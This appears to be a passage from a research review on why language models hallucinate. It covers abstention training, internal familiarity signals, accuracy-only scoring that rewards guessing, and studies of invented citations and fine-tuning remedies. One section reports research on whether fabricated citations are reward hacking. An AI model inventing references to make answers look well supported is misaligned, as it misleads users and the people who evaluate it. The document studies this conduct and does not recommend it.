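A few months later, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a similar default in the language model Llama 2 7B (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*). It came from the fine-tuning questions that the pretrained model could not answer. The model has little knowledge to build on for such questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer they usually get. It then gives that sort of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

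One experiment used multiple-choice training data in which the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C. A second experiment compared three models fine-tuned on trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often on unfamiliar test questions. The third was trained to answer "I don't know" equally often but to randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions did not depend on familiarity. Training a model on correct answers to unfamiliar questions can therefore teach it to guess.

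Reinforcement learning gave the same result. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but abstained when doing so scored 0.

These experiments used short questions and a model that is now old. Developers have since made such training routine. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 described fine-tuning their models to decline questions they couldn't answer.

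### Signals that a name is familiar

A model can only learn to abstain on unfamiliar questions if something inside it distinguishes them from familiar ones. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a very large set. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only for known items and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. The name LeBron James activated the first, and the name of an invented player, Wilson Brown, activated the second.

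They then changed the strength of these features while the model answered 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time, and removing it from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

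The autoencoders were built for the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Next-token prediction had therefore produced a signal of familiarity without rewarding the model for admitting ignorance. This counts against the strong reading of premise 5, that the model has no usable trace of the difference.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known entities switch that default off. It answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines when asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. It can also make up an answer without this intervention if it recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person.

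The economist's case would fit this explanation well. Four published papers might make her name familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but a familiar name can't distinguish her real titles from an invented fifth. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Later tests have given conflicting results about how much control such signals have. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) studied Gemma-4-12B, which refused to answer questions about seven well-known athletes, mostly ones that its internal activity marked as less familiar. Changing the familiarity signal could eliminate refusals or make them universal. But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found an internal direction that perfectly separated real names from invented ones but made refusal less likely. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia",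 the model was about to repeat the invented name, and that tendency outweighed the signal that the name was fake. Researchers may thus be able to read a signal that the model doesn't use to abstain.

### A late and weak correction

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary information. The paper compared each model's highest score for a token that starts an answer with its highest score for one that starts an abstention, both measured before the model wrote anything. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

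The difference also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Given one of each, the answerable question had the larger difference about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a median of 5% of each model's components. The components that favoured answering acted mostly in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

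Strengthening the late components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that used the contributions of all these components raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions to 13%. These figures imply that it still failed to abstain on about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable ones. The study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a wrong birthday.

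### Why a guess never loses

A model with a partly usable signal of its own ignorance may still answer if training doesn't reward it for abstaining. Developers mostly compare models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs, because at least one answer has some chance of being right.

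"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for "I don't know". Even WildBench's guidelines could rank an abstention below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this doesn't measure fabrication, since a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have a perfect calibration score.

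The standard remedy is to penalize errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so the model should always guess. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. For a blind guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 makes abstaining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues call the goal behavioral calibration, in which a model abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold set by the penalty.

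The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. Comparing the two runs suggests that only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, versus 43% of the answers it gave in the first run. It had therefore been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is further evidence against the strong reading of premise 5.

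### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the scoring rule in the question. To test how this affects incentives, they gave four leading models a simple safeguard against hallucination. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Each cell shows the score without the safeguard and then with it.

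| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard raised every model's score when the rule was stated but lowered every score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out.

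The middle column overstates the benefit of stating the penalty. When errors carried no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different procedure. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard also improved scores when the question didn't mention the penalty. The benefit of stating the penalty is that a model can abstain when errors are penalized and guess when they aren't, without losing accuracy. Even without the safeguard, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

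The experiment tested what evaluations reward and did not train any model on the new scores. The reinforcement-learning experiment on Llama 2 is more direct evidence that changing the reward changes behaviour, though on a much smaller scale. The models also responded imperfectly to stated penalties. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

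### How often models answer when they don't know

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 10 abstentions has a rate of 75%, although it is wrong on only 30% of the questions.

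In 2026, Live in the Future reported hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have replaced all three. The site also claims that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one, but it calculated this by dividing the hallucination rate by accuracy, which has a different denominator because it is a share of all questions.

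The same measure can be calculated from Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results for the condition with no stated rule. For the four larger models, the error rate is the accuracy minus the score with a penalty of 1, so the figures are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
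| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave by far the most correct answers and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were similarly accurate when both guessed freely, but one abstained on most questions and the other on very few. Knowledge alone can't explain that difference, and the most likely cause is later training.

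### Rewards that reinforce false statements

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model more likely to repeat its own fabrications. Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning often scores only the final answer. If that answer is right, training makes the whole text more probable, including any false statements in the reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tested whether models memorize those statements.

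In one experiment, researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions, in separate runs on trivia and on a collection of articles and stories. They extracted false statements from attempts that ended in a correct answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as an option. They then tested versions of the model saved before and after the update that had rewarded the statement. On average, the models chose the false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after the update. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

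The models remembered false statements that they had corrected later in the same reasoning almost as well as those they had never corrected. The effect was generally stronger for harder questions, perhaps because the training method gives more weight to a correct answer when most attempts fail.

Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", which was correct because every remaining option was false. After the update, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average, with drops of about 4 to 18 points depending on the model and dataset. Statements outside the training set showed no consistent drop.

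Choosing "None of the above" is not quite the same as saying "I don't know", and picking a false statement from a list doesn't mean the model would produce it unprompted. But the probability of the false statements as free text also rose sharply after the update. Training can turn a passing guess into something the model recalls much like a fact. The direct cause is that training rewards particular words, and a preference for simple fits plays no obvious part.

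### What implicit regularization adds

Incentives explain the choice between answering and abstaining better than implicit regularization does. In the Llama 2 experiments, changing the reward for abstention was enough to switch the model from guessing to abstaining. Both versions started from the same pretrained model and were given the same questions, so the pretrained fit can't account for the difference.

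Incentives don't determine which false answer a model gives, but low-rank bias may help explain why it gives one rather than another. It may also help explain why training to abstain works on names that don't appear in the training data. If unfamiliar questions all lead to the same default, a limited number of examples labelled "I don't know" could change the answers to many other such questions. The same tendency would then spread abstention as well as it spreads invented details. The 2024 experiments fit this account, but they did not test whether low-rank weights were responsible.

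Penalties also work only if the model's confidence reflects whether its answer is correct. If a model is 95% confident in the wrong birthplace because of a surname, answering still maximizes its expected score under a penalty of 9, and the answer will be a fabrication. Guo and Li's result on limited memory suggests that no threshold can filter out every such case. Implicit regularization could contribute to this overconfidence, since long training with cross-entropy can turn a slight preference into near certainty.

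The negative scores at high penalties show that leading models are overconfident, but they don't show whether this comes from pretraining or later training. GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, which suggests that later training causes the overconfidence.

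## What invented citations show

Citations are a good way to compare these explanations because anyone can check whether a paper exists, and its citation count roughly indicates how often it appeared in a model's training data.

### Invented references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work and matched 95.1% of the references. They then removed non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and looked up the remainder on Google Scholar.

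Some references still had no match, but formatting errors and obscure sources had also left some references unmatched in papers written before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the unmatched rate before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess, rather than labeling individual references as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If those trends lasted until December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This is probably an underestimate, since the method misses real titles with false authors or dates.

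*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares this with a narrower audit of biomedical papers, which looked for individual fabrications. The audit found at least one fabrication in about 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023, and in 1 in 277 in early 2026.

Models invent references far more often than these rates suggest, since most published references don't come from a model and authors catch some of the invented ones. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of the responses, the suggested title matched no paper. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

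Zhao and colleagues also found that authors named in invented references on arXiv were 22.2% less likely than other cited authors to match any researcher's profile. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. This suggests that models pick prominent people. The audit can't show whether they also pick people from the right field, because it accepted a match only if the person's work was close to the topic of the citing paper.

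### Model size and the popularity of a topic

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of what models can recall. The researchers asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and evaluated the 8,913 references they received. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million papers in the database OpenAlex, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance rating to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

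Their main analysis used 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all of them "dense", which means that they use every parameter for every token. Across 3,661 references, this curve fitted best:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of papers on the topic. One of the 24 topics happens to be the hypothetical economist's own, microfinance loan repayment. The curve gives these values:

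| Topic | Papers | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 767,282 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Microfinance loan repayment | 1,341 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Multiplying a model's size by ten raises the fitted quality as much as moving to a topic with more than 1,000 times as many papers.

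The curve explains 60% of the variance. Size alone accounts for 42 points and topic for the other 18. Smith and colleagues report that size explains more, 74% to 94%, within single model families, but each of those fits uses only three to six models. Much of the remaining variance comes from differences between models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 8B only 0.05. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters averaged 0.61 and 0.45.

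Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. Among references that named a real paper, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The same trend held across ten models from four families.

The weakest models' errors followed patterns. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues regard such names as common surnames used to fill an empty slot, not attempts to recall a particular researcher.

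The study is observational, and larger models may also have had better training data. The number of papers on a topic is only a stand-in for how much text about it a model was trained on, and topics with more papers also have more facts to remember. One of the researchers, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, but the other four ran the validation without his ratings. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings. In every disagreement, it had failed to confirm a real paper, so its mistakes would make models look worse than they are.

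### Recall as a signal above noise

Smith and colleagues base the curve on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If concept $i$ has direction $v_i$, retrieving it gives

$$r_i = \langle v_i, v_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle$$

The first term is the concept's own signal, and the sum is interference from everything else. Two random directions of length 1 in $N$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. (Benign overfitting relies on the same small overlaps to keep one example's noise from affecting others.) In this account, frequent mentions strengthen a concept's signal, and a larger model has more dimensions, which reduces interference. The model recalls a concept when the concept's signal exceeds the interference.

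This is a version of the storage explanation in which memories fade gradually. It fits the intermediate cases, where a model names a real paper but gets some details wrong. It would also explain where fillers come from, because if the signal for the economist's own titles is too weak, the strongest remaining signals belong to better-known papers and people.

The fit only modestly supports superposition. Smith and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve because it stays between 0 and 1, and they say their theory motivates this choice but doesn't imply it. Their data also can't be used to test the assumptions about signal and dimensions separately. Any account in which recall improves with both size and frequency could produce a similar curve.

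### Which details fail first

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, and above about 1,000 citations the model reproduced references almost word for word.

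That threshold is rough because it comes from one model and a small sample. The longer version of the study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), puts it at 1,248, the citation count of a single paper. There are also exceptions well above it. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong venue and year for a paper with 12,218 citations. It also produced the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", apparently by merging two famous papers by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with the titles of later surveys. The prompt had told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure.

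In the 68 partly wrong references, accuracy improved with citation count, and titles and first authors improved at lower counts than co-authors and journals did. Niimi suggests this is because blogs and lectures often mention a paper's title and first author but leave the other details to reference lists. The accuracy of the year had almost no relation to citation count, and Niimi thinks the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular.

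Topaz and colleagues got a very different result for publication years. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, 95.8% had the right year and 97.1% had the right journal. The two samples are biased in opposite directions, because Niimi's analysis of details excludes completely correct references, while the biomedical figures exclude papers that the model remembered too poorly to identify. Neither shows how often models get the year right in general.

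In both studies, models often got author lists wrong. In the biomedical study, 51.7% of the same references had a correct author list, and the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked 108,000 references that nine models generated on 50 computer-science topics. Every model got author names wrong more often than any other part of the reference. When asked for five references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got the title right in 45.8%, the year in 43.0%, the venue in 39.8% and the authors in 16.0%.

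This order fits premise 4, that plausible answers about arbitrary facts are usually wrong, because a paper's topic is a much better guide to its journal than to its list of co-authors. But part of the difference arises because a list is right only if every name is right. A model that gets each of five names right 80% of the time, independently, gets the whole list right only 33% of the time. Models also recall titles much better than author lists, although titles are about as arbitrary, so how often the training text repeats a detail seems to matter as well as how predictable it is.

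### Distorted papers and borrowed parts

Invented citations, taken whole, tend to vary between runs and between models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 citations from ten models and ran each prompt three times. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, while those it gave in two or more matched 88.9% of the time. When three or more models gave the same title, it was real 95.6% of the time. This pattern would be expected if nothing in the training data favours a particular false title. Parts of a reference can still repeat, as the surname "Smith" did.

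Naser also concludes that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones, since only 6% of the unmatched citations resembled no known paper. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the unmatched citations (58.3%) narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and a web search found that about 95% of a sample of these were real. The other unmatched citations could have titles that resemble real ones by chance, particularly in a field where many titles follow the same formula.

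Individual cases show borrowing more clearly. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. In Niimi's marketing example, GPT-4.1 invented a paper on customer value. Its author list began with the surnames of two people who had written a real paper together, its title began like that of another paper, and the journal was real.

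### When models offer a citation

All these tests prompt models for references, and the request affects whether they give any. The ten models Naser tested gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to similar questions without that request.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models with later versions of the same models, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the later versions but not in the base models.

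Naboulsi wanted to know whether the fabrication came from missing knowledge or from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Invented references could earn such a score because they make an answer look well supported to anyone who doesn't check them. Naboulsi predicted that later training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to invent a reference was strongest, but the rise didn't follow that pattern. Naboulsi considers reward hacking possible but unproven, because models that had simply learned to follow instructions would also cite more when asked.

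Later training may change how often a model cites sources more than it changes how well the model recalls them. When Chen and colleagues had a base model and its instruction-tuned version fill in reference forms, the two did about equally well: the base model got 5.0% of references completely correct, and the tuned version got 6.8%.

DeepSeek's models show the same distinction. V4 Pro scored 0.85 in Smith and colleagues' test, well above the 0.63 of the smaller and older R1. But *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), which tested models on research mathematics without internet access, found that V4 Pro cited far more than R1 and a larger share of its references were fake (20.1% against 10.2%). *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that newer models have learned to cite what a search tool finds and keep citing when they don't have one.

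Some models now decline to answer instead of inventing citations. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the biomedical prompts and had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. Among the prompts it answered, the rate was 21.3%.

### Predictions and observations

The table sets these findings against what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Explanation | Expected in citations | Observed |
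|---|---|---|
| Minimum norm | Fillers typical of a large group | Common surnames in weak models; prominent authors in invented references |
| Low rank | Details that carry over along links in the data | Surnames of real co-authors together on an invented paper, but only in single cases |
| Double descent | A peak in fabrication at some model size | No peak between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters |
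| Singletons | Errors about facts that appear once | More errors on rare papers, but also errors on papers with thousands of citations |
| Limited storage | Better recall in larger models, especially of rare papers | Both, but with large differences between models of equal size |
| Incentives | Large effects of later training on citing and declining | Both, though no study changed the reward itself |

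Errors on rare papers are consistent with almost every explanation in the table. A paper that a model has barely seen has little weight of its own under minimum norm, is more likely to be a singleton, and is among the first things lost when storage is limited. Invented details that are typical of a field are also weak evidence for any one explanation. *GhostCite* (2026) explains invented references as combinations of a field's most probable names, venues and terms, which any model that learns word frequencies could produce.

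Errors on well-known papers do distinguish between the explanations. A paper with 12,218 citations appears more than once in the training data, so the statistical bound gives no reason to expect a wrong venue. Kalai and Vempala made the same point about references in general. The effect of model size supports the same conclusion. The singleton rate, or the share of facts that appear only once, depends on the training data and not on the model, so it would be the same for two models trained on the same text. If the Llama 3.1 models share most of their data, the bound can't explain why the largest recalls papers that the smallest doesn't.

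Either limited storage or slow learning could explain both results. A larger model may need fewer repetitions to learn a reference, even if the smaller one still has room for it. Citation studies can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't measure how much of a model's capacity is used or how often each paper appeared in its training data.

The absence of a peak is evidence against double descent as an explanation for these models' fabrications. It doesn't refute double descent itself, because the estimated threshold is at far larger sizes.

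The storage explanation also predicts that some inventions should receive the same confidence as facts. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's internal activity. The probes separated wrong details from correct ones with scores of 0.81 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on one detail, such as the title, did little better than chance on another, such as the year. These results suggest that many invented details produce different internal activity from recalled ones, which counts against the strong reading of premise 5. But the probes may have relied partly on how the references looked. Naser's classifier scored 0.88 from the text alone, using clues such as the number of authors and the absence of "et al."

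Direct evidence is weakest for implicit regularization, because every study here compares finished models that differ in data, size and later training, and none varies only the optimizer. The findings also conflict on how structured the invented citations are. In many fields the last author is usually the most senior, but Zhao and colleagues found this pattern 12 percentage points weaker in invented references. That looks more like filling each author slot separately with a well-known name than like copying a real team. The marketing example, with its two real co-authors, looks more like a learned association. Researchers could test which is more typical by checking whether people listed together in invented references have really published together more often than random pairs of equally prominent people in the same field.

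## Regularization, model size and length of training as remedies

If models fabricate details because of which solution training reaches among the many that fit the data, then changing that solution should change how often they fabricate. Developers can stop training earlier, penalize large weights, restructure the weight matrices, switch optimizers, push a model to memorize more, or change its size. Few experiments on these changes measure fabrication. Some measure memorization, or how well a model reproduces its training text, and many measure accuracy, where a wrong answer and an abstention get the same score.

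### Early stopping

Gradient descent learns shared patterns well before it learns the exceptions to them, so stopping pretraining early would mainly leave a model without rare facts. Early stopping should work better in fine-tuning, where the model already has most of the facts it needs and mainly has to learn how to answer. Facts that are new to the model act like exceptions, so it should fit them last, and stopping early should avoid any harm from learning them.

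Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that newer ones have since replaced. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" A fact counted as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten prompts, even with 16 sampled answers to each. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, stopping either when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, when the model fitted every example. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

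| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Stopped early | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Known reliably | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Known on some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Known weakly | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Long training did little harm unless the facts were new or nearly new to the model. When the model was fine-tuned on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered beforehand was 95.6% with early stopping but 55.8% after 50 epochs. Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, which is reasonable here because fine-tuning taught the model to answer every question, so a wrong answer was usually a specific false one.

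Newer models behave the same way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists similar findings for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

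Good evidence therefore supports early stopping in fine-tuning, although it comes from a measure that is only close to fabrication. However, the model doesn't learn the new facts, so early stopping doesn't help a developer who wants to teach them. It also offers little for pretraining, where a model sees most of its text only once or a few times.

### How new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the damage: the model might be learning to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the answers, it might be running out of storage, or the new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned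 all the new facts in both cases. A million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

If the cause were a shortage of storage or a learned habit of answering, the damage should have been similar in both cases. If the cause is interference, the damage should grow with the similarity between new and old names. The researchers tested this with 10,000 facts and two intermediate kinds of name, measuring similarity inside the model before fine-tuning.

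| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this by treating the model's memory as a matrix $W$ that turns the representation $k$ of a place into scores for countries. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the matrix by

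$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_{\text{Greece}}$ is the output direction for Greece, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The score of Greece for Milan then changes in proportion to $k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top k_{\text{Milan}}$, the overlap between the two places' representations. If that overlap is large, enough facts of this kind can push Greece above Italy.

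This resembles premise 3, that the fit gives unseen cases an answer of the right kind, except that here the answer spreads to a case the model used to answer correctly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that the answers in newly learned facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

### Penalties on weights and on outputs

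Kaplan and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage with weight decay at several strengths, a penalty on moving away from an earlier snapshot of the weights, and LoRA. None helped much. Accuracy on the old facts ended between 78% and 84%, against 78% for ordinary fine-tuning.

A penalty on changes in the model's output worked much better. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy. They then continued training with a second term in the loss, which in outline is

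$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \text{KL}(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

The second term keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of the frozen copy. With this method, called self-distillation, accuracy on the old facts stayed at 91%, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Self-distillation also worked on 15,000 examples of ordinary instruction data. Accuracy on old facts ended at 85.2%, compared with 79.5% for standard fine-tuning, and the model followed instructions slightly better.

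The failure of the weight penalties is some evidence against the idea that simpler fits are safer. In a linear model, gradient descent already ends at the exact fit nearest to the pretrained weights. A penalty on distance from a snapshot of the weights strengthens this bias toward small changes, but even a small change can alter many answers. In these experiments, a stronger penalty protected old facts only by stopping the model from learning new ones.

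Weight decay in pretraining raises a different problem because it keeps shrinking every weight, so a weight holds its size only if the training data keep reinforcing it. Many examples reinforce a shared pattern, but only the few that contain a rare fact reinforce that fact. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the common decay setting of 0.1, a weight that gets no further reinforcement keeps 74% of its size after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000.

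In the example of the economists with shared and private features, adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the squared loss changes the stranger's score from $s/(n+1)$ to $s/(n+1+\lambda)$, and each private weight fills only $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its gap. Suppose 90 of 100 economists have the label +1 and ten have −1.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Score of a stranger | Score of the 90 | Score of the ten exceptions |
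|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

At a penalty of 2, the model gets all ten exceptions wrong, but its prediction for a stranger hardly changes. Weight decay does weaken associations that rest on few examples. In a group of three economists who all have the label +1, the same penalty lowers the stranger's score from 0.75 to 0.5. Weight decay should therefore curb a spurious association only if the association is rare. In factored matrices, it favors a small nuclear norm, which can even help associations spread.

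Zhou and colleagues tested whether their small networks, which add up three images, retain rare facts. They added ten unusual characters to the training data, each appearing once with its own label from 0 to 9, then tested the networks on sums involving two of them. Without weight decay, the test loss was between 0.14 and 0.18 in the three networks that processed each image separately. With a decay of 0.5, it rose to between 0.64 and 2.87, but the average training loss was still no higher than about 0.05, because an average can hide the failure to retain a few rare items.

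The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using different strengths of weight decay. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, stronger decay steadily narrowed the gap between the loss on new text and on training text, so the model retained less information specific to its training text. They did not test whether it lost facts or only wording.

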